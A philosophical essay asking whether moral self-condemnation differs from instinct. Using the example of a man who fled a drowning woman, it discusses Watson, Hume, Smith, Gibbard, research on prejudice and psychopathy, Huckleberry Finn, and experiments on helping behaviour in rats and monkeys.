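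Huxley's citizens also show that a desire's order reveals little about its origin. Conditioning could give someone a desire about his desires, and natural selection might do the same. So even if the man's self-condemnation were a second-order desire, its content might come from an untaught aversion to his own cowardice. He would still have to be able to think about his desires, but that ability need not be the source of his disapproval.

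### Wanting and valuing

Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value. A person's values, on his account, are the ends and principles that the person, when calm and not deceiving himself, would say make up a good and defensible life. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson held that the mother sees no merit in drowning the child, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh, and that she wants to do it in spite of herself.

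Watson described values as mostly about what to do. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Once they have decided, they naturally want the corresponding desire to be effective, so this second-order volition comes from the judgement.

This describes the man on the bank better than Frankfurt's account does. That evening he may think about the woman and the hand he didn't hold out, and conclude that he should have stayed, without thinking about his fear at all. If he then wishes he had been less afraid, it is because he has already condemned what his fear led him to do. So he probably doesn't have to think about his fear before he can judge his flight, as Korsgaard's account seems to require. He must remember the flight as something he did, but that is a thought about his act rather than his fear.

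Watson admitted that it is hard to say what valuing is. It can't just be feeling guilty. He described someone brought up never to divorce, who still recoils from it although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but Watson thought that this aversion is as independent of his judgement as hunger is. Valuing need not be moral either, because the bailiff might calmly decide that a good life for him consists in getting rich. So Watson explains how someone can reject a desire without a higher desire, but not what makes the rejection a judgement of *wrongness*.

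### Thinking about an impulse and controlling it

Even if desires about desires are not moral judgements, they might matter because they let people control themselves. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, who believes that some animals act from moral motives without examining them, has argued against this idea. In an essay for IAI, a philosophy website, he described the opposing view that someone acts morally only if he can scrutinise his motives in the light of his moral principles. People who hold this view often assume that scrutiny gives a person control over his motives that an animal lacks.

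Rowlands thinks this assumption relies on what he and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, call the miracle of the meta. This is the mistake of supposing that a higher-order state can give lower-order states a property they lack, without explaining how the higher-order state got that property. One of their examples is the theory that a pain is conscious only if the person in pain has a thought about it. If that thought has to be conscious, the theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. If it is unconscious, they find it mysterious how it could make the pain conscious.

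The same dilemma arises for control:

1. Suppose that a man is at the mercy of his impulses, and that thinking about them is supposed to give him control.
2. Either he controls what he thinks about them or he does not.
3. If he does, we have assumed that he has control and have not explained it.
4. If he does not, he is at the mercy of his thoughts as well as his impulses.

A man who panics in a river may also panic about his panic, or find himself thinking that everyone would run. Being aware of his fear will not help him if his next thought is as involuntary as the fear.

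Rowlands's argument is convincing against the view that adding a level of thought is enough to make a person's conduct up to him. However, it doesn't show that thoughts about impulses never change what people do. The thought "I'm only panicking" might calm a swimmer even if it came to him unbidden, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without controlling its own setting. The argument also doesn't show that a person must control an impulse to condemn it. The unwilling addict may think it wrong to spend his children's food money on drugs and still be unable to stop.

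### Unwanted thoughts of harming others

We can use urges like the one Watson's mother had to test whether condemning an impulse is the same as wanting to be rid of it. Psychologists use the word "intrusions" for unwanted thoughts, images and impulses that come to mind unbidden. In *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*, Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014) conducted structured interviews with 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, and 93.6% reported at least one intrusion in the previous three months.

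The interviews covered thoughts such as a feeling of contamination, an image of one's house on fire and a sudden urge to hurt someone, according to Live Science's *Most People Have Unwanted, Worrying Thoughts*. The 93.6% is therefore not the proportion who had thought of hurting someone. Doubts were the most common kind of intrusion, and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common. Students may differ from other people, but the study still makes it hard to regard unwanted thoughts as peculiar to the mentally ill.

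Radomsky drew this conclusion himself in a statement that HuffPost (2014) reported. He said that most people who have a thought about jumping off a balcony tell themselves it is strange or silly, while people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may worry that it means they are suicidal. People with OCD have such thoughts more often and find them more upsetting, but the thoughts themselves seem no different from other people's.

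Suppose that two cooks chopping onions each have a sudden urge to stab a guest. Both are certain that it would be wrong, and neither does it. One thinks "how odd" and goes on chopping. The other is horrified, locks the knives away and spends the night trying to get rid of the urge. Her second-order desire to be free of the urge is much stronger than his, but she need not think stabbing people is any worse than he does. Her desire reflects how much the urge frightens her and what she fears it reveals about her. If condemning an impulse were the same as wanting to be rid of it, the calm cook would hardly condemn his at all.

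Some people judge a thought to be almost as bad as the deed. Psychologists call this moral thought-action fusion, and in 1996 Roz Shafran, Dana Thordarson and Stanley Rachman published a questionnaire that measures it separately from the belief that thinking about an event makes it more likely. People without OCD show it too. In 2001 Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin reported that American Jews and Protestants judged certain actions equally bad, but Protestants judged a person who only thought about having an affair or harming an animal more harshly than Jews did. This was partly because the Protestants were more inclined to believe that people can control their thoughts and that thoughts lead to action. So people who condemn a thought may do so partly because they regard it as something a person does.

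If a thought or impulse is unchosen, it seems a mistake to call it wrong in the way an act is wrong, because an urge that comes over someone isn't something he does. A "wrong" impulse is better described as one it would be wrong to act on. People can still act wrongly in how they treat an impulse. The squash player didn't choose his urge to hit his opponent, but he can choose to spend the evening picturing the blow with relish, or to arrange a rematch when he knows he may lose his temper.

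The man at the river condemns himself for leaving. He has no reason to condemn himself for his surge of fear, since he didn't choose that either. If the fear moved his legs as a tremor moves a patient's hand, he may be wrong to blame himself for the first few steps, but he can still ask whether he could have turned round once he reached the bank.

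## Moral feelings corrected by a shared standard

Watson left open what makes the man's rejection of his own flight a moral one. Sentimentalists, who think that moral judgements rest on feelings, answer that he disapproves of his flight as he would of anyone else's. His disapproval is still a feeling, but he has corrected it to allow for the fact that the flight was his own.

This would also help Hume explain how the man can wonder whether his disapproval is correct. If there is a standard position from which to feel, his actual feeling can differ from what he would feel there.

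### Hume's general point of view

The idea of a standard position comes from Hume's *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, where he answers an objection to his own theory. He thought moral approval comes from sympathy, by which he meant the tendency of feelings to pass from one person to another. We approve of a generous man because we share some of the pleasure he gives to the people around him. The objection is that approval does not seem to vary with sympathy. We sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England.

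Hume replied that people learn to allow for their own position. To judge a man's character, they ignore whether he is their friend, compatriot or rival. They imagine how his qualities affect the people who deal with him, and sympathise with those people. For example, a shopkeeper may hate the competitor who has taken half her customers, but when she considers how he treats his customers and staff, she may find nothing to blame.

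People make these corrections largely for practical reasons. Everyone's position keeps changing, and if each of us spoke only from his own, we would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss anyone's character. Hume compared this to the way people correct what they see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful.

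The corrected feeling is usually fainter than the original, and sometimes we do not feel it at all. Hume admitted that a diligent servant may arouse more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, although the master would not call the servant more admirable. Where feelings are too hard to change, he wrote, we correct only our language. When we blame a crime in ancient history as much as one committed nearby, we mean that the ancient crime would make us just as indignant if it were equally close.

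So someone can blame an act without feeling much about it. This fits badly with Hume's claim that by calling an action vicious you mean only that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. He would do better to say that the judgement is about what one *would* feel from the general point of view. The man on the bank could then be right or wrong in how he judges his flight. But his judgement would be a belief about what he would feel, and Hume denied that beliefs alone move anyone. The man might correctly predict that he would disapprove from the general point of view and still not care.

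Hume also thought that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality in the person. His theory therefore suits judgements of character better than the judgement at the river. A firefighter who has been steady for twenty years and runs away once may condemn what she did that day without thinking she is a coward.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), paid more attention to how people judge themselves. He thought that we approve of another person's conduct when we imagine ourselves in his situation and find that we can share the feelings that moved him. To judge our own conduct, we have to imagine seeing it as a fair and impartial spectator would. Smith wrote that he divides himself, as it were, into two persons, one who judges and one who is judged.

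The man at the river might imagine a stranger on the far bank who knows how cold the water was and how fast it rose, but has no connection with him or the woman. The stranger can share the man's terror up to a point. If the stranger still disapproves of the man for leaving a woman who was within arm's reach, the man will come to disapprove of himself too.

This procedure removes the bias of self-love. Smith observed that a vast landscape of woods and mountains seemed to do no more than cover the little window where he wrote, and he thought other people's interests look small to us in the same way. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, perhaps considers the effects on trade, and then sleeps soundly, though he would not sleep at all if he were going to lose his little finger the next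 day.

Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million lives to save his finger. Smith denied that benevolence could explain this, since the man's benevolence had been too weak to trouble him much that evening. He attributed the horror to "reason, principle, conscience", but went on to describe the motive as a stronger love, that of what is honourable and noble. Smith's judge therefore relies on a feeling too, though not on the sympathy for others that Darwin later put at the centre of conscience.

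Smith may have dismissed instinct too quickly here. People might have an untaught aversion to *causing* deaths that is much stronger than their sorrow over deaths they only hear about. That would explain both the sound sleep and the horror without an impartial spectator.

Smith also argued against the inborn sense of right and wrong that some of his contemporaries believed in. If we perceived the ugliness of passions through a special faculty, he argued, we should judge our own passions more accurately than anyone else's, because they are closest to it, but in fact we judge our own worst. This is a good reason to think that any inborn sense of our own wrongdoing is unreliable, but not that we have none. A working sense can be overwhelmed, as when a cook with a mouthful of chilli can't tell whether the soup needs salt.

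Smith argued instead that people learn to judge themselves from one another. He wrote that a human being who grew up alone could no more think about the merit of his own feelings than about the beauty of his face, because he would have no mirror. In company, he sees that people approve of some of his passions and are disgusted by others, and he begins to have feelings about his feelings. Shaftesbury had thought reflection alone was enough for this. Finding out who was right would be difficult, because a person raised in isolation would also lack language, which might explain his failure to judge himself.

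Smith, like Darwin, thought that remorse usually comes once the passion has subsided, but he gave a different reason. For Darwin, the man regrets his flight because his sympathy has outlasted his fear. For Smith, losing the fear only removes an obstacle to judging fairly, and the spectator must still take into account how frightening the river was. The climber who turned back below the summit is therefore no problem for Smith's account, since a spectator who knew about his chest pains would approve of his decision.

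But Smith thought people can judge themselves unfairly even when they are calm. Because it is unpleasant to think badly of ourselves, we often avoid examining what we did, and may even try to revive an old resentment to make our conduct seem justified. The man at the river, for example, might have begun by evening to remember the woman as careless.

Smith thought the remedy was to have general rules. We form them from our feelings about what other people do, when our own interests do not distort our view, and then use them to correct our feelings. Someone who sees a man murder a trusting friend detests the crime at once, without consulting a rule, and resolves never to do anything like it. Later, when he is furious with an enemy and killing him seems perfectly just, the rule he has formed can restrain him.

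### What the correction requires

To correct a feeling as Hume or Smith described, a creature must be able to imagine how things look from another position and recognise that its own position has affected what it feels. Sympathy requires neither ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chimpanzees sometimes hug the loser of a fight, possibly because they share its distress. To judge the fight in Smith's way, a chimpanzee would also have to consider whether the loser had deserved it, and reach the same answer if the loser were its rival. According to the same entry, Hume denied that animals have a sense of virtue and vice, and Frans de Waal, who credits apes with a good deal of empathy, is reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being because "sentiments do not suffice".

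So these sentimentalists agree with Korsgaard that moral judgement takes more than instinct, but they disagree with her about what else it takes. They think it takes imagination, memory and practice in talking to other people, applied to feelings that people already have.

Correction may be necessary only for a good judgement, not for every judgement. A woman who condemns her neighbour out of spite has still condemned him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar complaint, that such theories confuse how we get our moral attitudes right with what it takes to have any. This seems correct as far as it goes. But if someone pointed out to the spiteful woman that she wouldn't mind if her brother had done the same thing, and she saw no relevance in this, we could reasonably suspect that she was only telling us whom she disliked. Perhaps someone can judge an act wrong without having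 corrected his feeling, but only if he can see why it might need correcting.

### Hume's argument about incest

Sentimentalists must also explain what the man recognises when he judges that he did wrong. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume attacked philosophers who thought that right and wrong consist in relations that reason can discover, much as it discovers relations between numbers. *Notes on Hume's Treatise* gives Samuel Clarke as one English example.

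Hume asked why incest is criminal in human beings and perfectly innocent in animals, although the animals are related to each other in just the same way. His opponents might answer that animals do not have enough reason to see that it is wrong, whereas people do and ought to restrain themselves. Hume thought this was circular, and his reply can be set out in steps:

1. According to the answer, incest is wrong only for beings whose reason can see that it is wrong.
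2. But reason can see that an act is wrong only if the act is wrong already.
3. So seeing the wrongness cannot be what makes the act wrong.
4. If the relation between the partners makes it wrong, it is wrong for animals too, and they simply fail to notice.
5. Hardly anyone believes that, so the wrongness does not consist in the relation.

As he put it, "Reason must find them, and can never produce them", where "them" refers to moral duties.

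The first three steps are convincing. If the man's judgement that evening recognised a wrong, then his flight was wrong before he judged it, and would have been wrong even if he had never thought about it again. Explaining how he came to see the wrong therefore does not explain what made it wrong.

Step 4 is weaker, because the relevant facts may include what the agent can understand. If the man's dog had also been in the river and scrambled out beside him, both would have left the woman behind, but only the man would have known that she was likely to drown. Someone could hold that leaving her was wrong only for a creature that could understand this. The position isn't circular, because understanding that a person will drown is different from seeing that it is wrong to leave her. So an agent may have to be able to understand what it is doing in order to act wrongly, even though judging the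 act wrong doesn't make it wrong.

Hume compared a child who murders a parent to a sapling that grows up beneath its parent oak and eventually kills it. He considered a related reply, that the sapling had no will, and answered that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. Few people will accept this. Whether someone chose to kill is a fact we can discover, and it matters a great deal.

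Hume's own explanation was that the wrongness of an act lies in how observers feel about it. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until you look within yourself and find disapproval. On this view, incestuous animals are innocent because people do not disapprove of them. But the natural explanation for this lack of disapproval is that the animals do not know what they are doing, which is close to what Hume's opponents said.

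A follower of Kant can reject step 2, because she thinks reason makes the moral law rather than finding it. Even on her view, the man's judgement on the bank would not have made his running away wrong. The law would already have applied to him in the water, when he could have asked himself whether to run.

### Accepting a rule

Smith's general rules suggest another possibility, that the man judges his instinct by a norm he learned from other people. A norm is a rule about what to do that members of a group hold one another to. As with dominance and collaboration, people may comply only out of fear.

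Smith distinguished the dread of blame from the dread of being blameworthy. A man who has done something terrible may be certain that nobody will find out, and still be ashamed when he looks at it as an impartial spectator would. Praise also gives little pleasure to someone who knows he hasn't earned it. Suppose the villagers believe the man at the river tried to save the woman, and they congratulate him on his courage. He should be relieved if he was only afraid of blame, but if he holds himself to a standard, their congratulations will probably make him feel worse.

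The test is imperfect because dread of exposure can become a habit and persist where there is nothing to fear. Smith described the secret wrongdoer as trembling at what he would suffer if people knew. But habitual dread should arise over anything that people usually punish, whether or not it deserves punishment. A man who holds himself to a standard can decide that some things his neighbours would punish are not wrong.

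The American philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), based a theory of moral judgement on the acceptance of norms. Roughly, to think that an act was wrong is to accept norms that make it appropriate for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. The man on the bank can therefore think he did wrong without feeling guilty at that moment, as long as he thinks guilt is appropriate.

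Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, many people kept giving a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Gibbard suggested that they accepted a norm against hurting the stranger, and would have said so in any discussion, but were in the grip of norms about cooperating and doing one's part. The same distinction fits Watson's example of the man who recoils from divorce although he no longer sees anything wrong with it. He is still in the grip of the norm he grew up with, but he does not accept it.

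Critics have wondered whether Gibbard's definition is circular, because guilt may be the feeling that one has done wrong. To avoid the circle, he needs to describe guilt without that judgement, and it is not obvious that he can.

Another American philosopher, Shaun Nichols, argued in *Sentimental Rules* (2004) that moral judgement requires rules as well as feelings, because an earthquake that kills a child can distress us as much as a murder does, yet we don't think the earthquake did wrong. Many rules, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on, arouse little feeling, and people readily accept that the rules could have been different. But when a rule forbids something that already upsets us, Nichols thought, we treat the rule as more serious and as binding whatever anyone in charge says.

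Nichols tested this with disgust. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host had allowed it, as they would about hitting someone. People who were less easily disgusted were more willing to defer to the host. So strong feeling can make a mere rule of manners seem to apply whatever an authority says. This supports Nichols's account of how people come to regard some rules as special, but it also gives them a reason to be suspicious when a rule seems special to them.

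### Guilt about one's own prejudice

Experiments on prejudice offer some evidence about how people respond when their immediate reactions conflict with their standards. The psychologist Patricia Devine (1989) argued that racial stereotypes come to mind automatically, even in people who reject them. When she asked participants to list their thoughts, only the less prejudiced suppressed the stereotyped thoughts and replaced them with thoughts about equality.

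In 1991 Devine, Margo Monteith and two colleagues studied how people felt about such lapses. They asked White participants to imagine situations such as a Black person sitting down next to them on a bus. The participants rated how they *should* respond, how they *would* respond, and how they felt about the difference. Most expected to respond worse than they should. Among the less prejudiced participants, those with larger gaps between the two ratings felt more guilt and self-criticism, which the researchers called compunction. The more prejudiced participants tended to feel a vaguer discomfort. Later researchers found the same guilt among less prejudiced White adults of various ages, incomes and levels of education, not only students.

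Fear of other people's disapproval probably doesn't explain this. The more prejudiced participants would have faced at least as much disapproval, but they felt less guilt. The simplest explanation is that the less prejudiced participants held themselves to the standard, though perhaps their friends were stricter about prejudice.

Low-prejudiced people also seem to blame themselves for reactions they can't easily control. In *Self-Directed Versus Other-Directed Affect as a Consequence of Prejudice-Related Discrepancies*, Monteith, Devine and Zuwerink studied responses to gay men that were more or less controllable and more or less socially acceptable. Low-prejudiced participants felt bad about themselves for falling short of their standards, whatever the type of response. If it is a mistake to condemn an unchosen impulse as though it were an act, some of this guilt was misplaced. The participants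 may also have taken the impulse as a sign of what they were really like, just as Hume thought we judge actions as signs of character.

Monteith then examined what the guilt leads people to do. In an experiment published in 1993, she led some participants to believe they had rejected a gay applicant to law school because of his sexuality. Everyone then read an essay that dealt partly with why people respond in more prejudiced ways than they think they should. Low-prejudiced participants who believed they had rejected the applicant because of his sexuality spent longer on the essay than those who did not, and remembered more of the part about the causes. Highly prejudiced participants showed no significant difference in reading time. In a second experiment, low-prejudiced participants who had become aware of their lapses were slower to evaluate jokes about gay men and liked them less.

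Unlike the swallow in Darwin's story, which could only suffer, these participants looked for the cause of their reaction and became more careful. One would expect this if they thought the reaction was a mistake.

People's beliefs about the world also affect the feeling. Gill and Andreychik (2007), in *Explanation and Intergroup Emotion*, found that participants were especially likely to feel compunction about their lapses if they attributed the lower economic status of Black Americans to historical mistreatment. They found a similar pattern after inducing participants to admit that they would discriminate against Black men. The study does not show that the explanation caused the guilt, because people inclined to feel guilty may prefer that explanation. But it fits the sentimentalist view that moral feelings depend on how someone understands the situation.

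These experiments are limited evidence about instinct. Racial stereotypes are learned, so the conflict is between a habit and a standard. The researchers also asked the 1991 participants what they should do, whereas nobody asked the man on the bank.

### Psychopathy

If moral judgement is a corrected feeling, people who lack the relevant feelings should have trouble making moral judgements. Psychopaths are an obvious group to test, because psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, little empathy or remorse, and persistent antisocial behaviour.

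Psychologists have often used a task based on the work of Elliot Turiel, who found that young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Children typically say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They also tend to rate hitting as more serious and to explain that it hurts someone.

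In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave such a task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in high-security hospitals. The other offenders made the usual distinction, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair took this as evidence that they had missed an early stage of emotional development, in which a child learns to stop when someone else shows distress.

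However, the psychopaths treated talking in class like hitting, and said that both would be wrong even with permission. Blair had predicted the reverse, that they would treat hitting like talking in class. He suggested that they may have been trying to show that they had learned the rules, because they wanted to be released. If so, their answers are weak evidence of whether they could tell the two apart.

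In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the task in which offenders could not gain anything by calling every act immoral. They told 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the listed acts other people had judged morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and then asked them to sort the acts. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted. Intelligence and some component scores did, so the result doesn't exclude a narrower deficit. But the study had a much larger sample than Blair's, and its design removed the incentive that was the most obvious reason to distrust his result.

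A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld supports the same conclusion. It found real but small relationships between psychopathy and moral judgement, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths in general cannot tell right from wrong.

It is less clear that they judge anything wrong themselves. The offenders in the 2012 study had to match other people's verdicts, and an atheist who has studied Catholic doctrine can sort sins into mortal and venial without believing in sin. A psychopath might do well because he accepts the norm against hurting people, although it has no grip on him, or because he knows only that other people accept it. A sorting task cannot show which of these two possibilities, which Gibbard's distinction separates, is true of him.

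Other cases suggest that people can judge an act wrong while feeling little about it. Hume allowed that we can blame a distant crime without much indignation, and an exhausted nurse may feel nothing for a patient she has neglected, yet know that she has wronged him. But the nurse has had such feelings before, and presumably learned what neglect is partly through them. A psychopath may never have had them. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn from others which foods have gone off and usually be right, but he will be less reliable with a food nobody has told him about. Psychopaths may have the same problem with unfamiliar acts, but tests that use familiar ones, such as hitting, are poorly suited to revealing it.

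## Responding to moral reasons without reflection

A psychopath may know which acts people condemn without being moved by what makes them wrong. Someone else might be moved by what makes an act wrong without ever thinking the act wrong. Some philosophers believe that such a person is already sensitive to moral reasons, and that an animal could be too. A moral reason, in their sense, is a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. If responding to such facts were enough, the man at the river might need little that a rat lacks.

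### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. Everyone he knows regards helping a slave escape as stealing, and Miss Watson never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft sure he has done wrong.

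Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, read Huck's struggle over whether to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he meant fellow-feeling of every kind, and he insisted that it is not a moral judgement. He pointed out that all the reasons in the episode are on the side of Huck's conscience, for instance that Jim plans to steal his own children from a man who has never harmed Huck. When Jim calls out to him, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, without considering what friends owe each other.

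Other people follow a bad morality despite their sympathies. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, described exterminating the Jews as a heavy burden that he had a duty to bear. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a divided mind. Bennett argued that Himmler had sympathies and acted against them on principle.

On Bennett's reading, the episode supports those who distinguish moral judgement from instinct. Huck's sympathy keeps him from giving Jim up, but it involves no moral judgement, and the only judgement he makes goes against it. Afterwards he works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. It doesn't occur to him that his principles might be mistaken. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, as the poet Wilfred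 Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. But he didn't think people should always act on sympathy, since a mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor, however much she pities the child.

Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gave Huck more credit. She argued that people deserve praise for acting rightly if they are moved by whatever makes the act right, whether or not they know that it makes the act right. She imagined Ron, an extremist who would like to kill a woman named Tamara. He refrains because he thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though he sees nothing wrong with killing people in general. Ron avoids a wrong act because he believes it is wrong, but he deserves no praise, since Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

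Huck is in the opposite position. During his time with Jim, he has kept noticing, without ever thinking it over, that Jim shares his language, knowledge and superstitions. He even finds himself apologising to Jim. Arpaly suggested that Huck can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is an excellent moral reason not to. She stressed that Huck does not believe, even unconsciously, that he is doing the right thing.

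To decide between these readings, we would have to know what Huck would have done in other circumstances. If he had choked on his words in the same way while returning a stray dog he had grown fond of, Bennett's description would probably be enough. Arpaly allowed that Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted from some primitive mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes.

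Other philosophers doubt that Huck acts with as little moral belief as Arpaly supposed. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) argues that she mistakes an incomplete, provisional commitment to principles for unreflective responsiveness. Huck believes in loyalty to friends, although he thinks property rights outweigh it, so he may half accept a principle that covers Jim. James Montmarquet objected that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this requirement, appealing to how we respond to one another in everyday life.

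The man on the bank judged his own act, which Arpaly's account of praise doesn't cover, though the account may well be right. Huck judges his own act too, but wrongly. Seeing Jim as a person leads him to act well but doesn't correct his opinion of the act. So the example that best supports Arpaly's view of motivation also suggests that being moved by a moral reason is different from judging one's conduct. Arpaly regretted Huck's poor judgement, noting that someone who can't tell his virtues from his vices is likely to try to make himself worse.

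### Rats and monkeys that give up food

Huck could reflect, though he did it badly. Experiments with animals are a harder test, because the animals may be unable to reflect on their motives at all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sato and colleagues found in 2015 that rats would open a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves were quicker to learn this. When the rats could choose between freeing the companion and getting food, they tended to free the companion first.

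In *Good Dog?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Rowlands cites Russell Church's 1959 finding that rats would not push a lever for food if doing so shocked other rats. He also reports that in a similar test, one rhesus monkey refused food for twelve days. These experiments are closer to the river case than the rescues are, because the animal's own act would hurt another animal.

It is hard to tell what moved the animals. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, considers sympathy a reasonable explanation of the monkeys' refusal, though they may only have disliked the other monkey's reaction. A rat may open a door because it wants company. Keysers and colleagues, in a review summarised by Bownds (2022), suggest that animals detect danger by catching their companions' fear, and that approaching those in distress makes this easier. On that view, a rat that approaches a struggling companion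 may be finding out about a threat.

It is better established that rodents catch one another's feelings in some form. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, review evidence that rodents show signs of fear and pain when they witness fear and pain in others, and that this depends on brain regions central to human empathy. They add that nobody can know directly how this feels to the rodent.

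An experiment that gave a rat two levers, one that freed its companion from the water and one that lowered a soundproof shutter between them, might help separate the explanations. A rat that wanted only to end its own discomfort would have no reason to prefer the first lever. The finding about experienced rats separates the explanations less well, because a rat that has been in the water may sympathise more with its companion, or may simply find the companion's distress more alarming.

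### Rowlands's moral subjects

Suppose the rats do help because their companions are in distress. Philosophers have usually denied that this makes them moral, because animals are not responsible for what they do. Rowlands thinks this confuses two questions. He calls a creature a moral *agent* if we can hold it responsible and praise or blame it, and a moral *subject* if it sometimes acts for moral reasons. He believes some animals are moral subjects without being moral agents.

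His opponents assume that an animal has no control over its motives because it can't scrutinise them. They argue that without control, it makes no sense to say that the animal ought to act on a motive or resist it. Since a moral motive is one that a creature ought to act on or resist, they conclude that animals have no moral motives.

If Rowlands is right that scrutiny doesn't explain control, this argument fails at its first step. He also denies that every "ought" implies control. A smoker who wants to live a long time ought to stop smoking, even if he can't. Rowlands thinks that a dog ought, in a similar sense, to drag its injured companion off a busy road, simply because doing so would be good.

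"Ought" does have such a sense, but it applies even to things without motives. A tomato plant on a dark windowsill, for example, ought to get more light. So Rowlands still has to show that the dog's motive is a moral one.

His argument for this, which Monsó has developed, is externalist. What a feeling is about depends, on this view, on what reliably causes it rather than on what the creature thinks about it. A driver may grow uneasy because her engine sounds different, without being able to say what has changed, and her unease is still about the engine. Applied to a rat that rescues another from drowning, the reasoning goes like this:

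1. The rat catches its companion's distress through a mechanism that reliably responds to distress in others.
2. So the rat's own distress is about its companion's distress, even if the rat has no thoughts about it.
3. The same mechanism gives the rat an urge to help, so it helps because its companion is in distress.
4. The companion's distress is bad, and its badness is a moral reason to help.
5. So the rat acts for a moral reason, although it makes no judgement.

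Monsó goes further in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, arguing that a creature could act from empathy, as a moral emotion, even if it could not attribute mental states to anyone.

The last step has attracted the most criticism. In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring objects that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and do not act *for* them. Tom Sorell, in an exchange with Rowlands on IAI TV, warned that explaining animals' behaviour in terms designed for people risks anthropomorphism. His example was a five-year-old whose scribbles resemble a proof in formal logic. We could find reasons for each line, but they wouldn't be the child's reasons.

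The example is a little unfair to the rat. The child's marks match a proof by coincidence, but the companion's distress causes the rat's. Borchert and Dewey point out a problem with dismissing such cases. If people deserve praise whenever the reasons that move them are also the reasons that make their act right, then some animals deserve it too. Anyone who excludes the animals may have to exclude people who, like Huck, do right without realising it. Arpaly might answer that the rat has only a primitive mechanism, but she would then have to explain how Huck's unreflective perception of Jim differs from such a mechanism.

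Even if all five steps are sound, the rat has not judged anything it did. If one rat knocked its companion into the water and another only saw its companion fall in, both would catch the same distress and feel the same urge to open the door. The mechanism responds in the same way to the companion's suffering, whoever caused it. The man on the bank is troubled by his own part in what happened, and the externalist argument describes nothing like that in the rat.

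Distress caught from someone else also doesn't distinguish right acts from wrong ones. The mother in Bennett's example catches her child's terror whether a doctor is about to help him or a stranger is about to hurt him. She may correctly register that his terror is bad in both cases, but she can't tell from her feeling that she ought to ignore it when the doctor is about to help. Rowlands could accept this, because he claims only that animals act for moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction: a creature might respond to moral reasons in his sense without grasping rules or what is permissible.

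### Asking too much of moral creatures

The strictest accounts of moral judgement, such as Korsgaard's, require a creature to examine its own motives. Critics object that this over-intellectualises morality. Young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities would fail this requirement, and arguably so would many other adults. Some researchers credit even infants with a rudimentary moral sense. We also praise people who, like Darwin's rescuers, act without stopping to think.

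The usual reply is that the rescuer could have examined her motives, even though she didn't. This answers the objection for the rescuer, but not for the small child. A four-year-old who says "I shouldn't have pushed him" seems to be judging her own act, yet she may be unable to ask whether her anger gave her a reason to push. So the objection succeeds against anyone who holds that all moral judgement requires normative self-government. But it doesn't show that the child can judge her act without thinking about it. She has to remember that she pushed him and regard it as something she shouldn't have done, which is less than Korsgaard requires but more than the rat needs.

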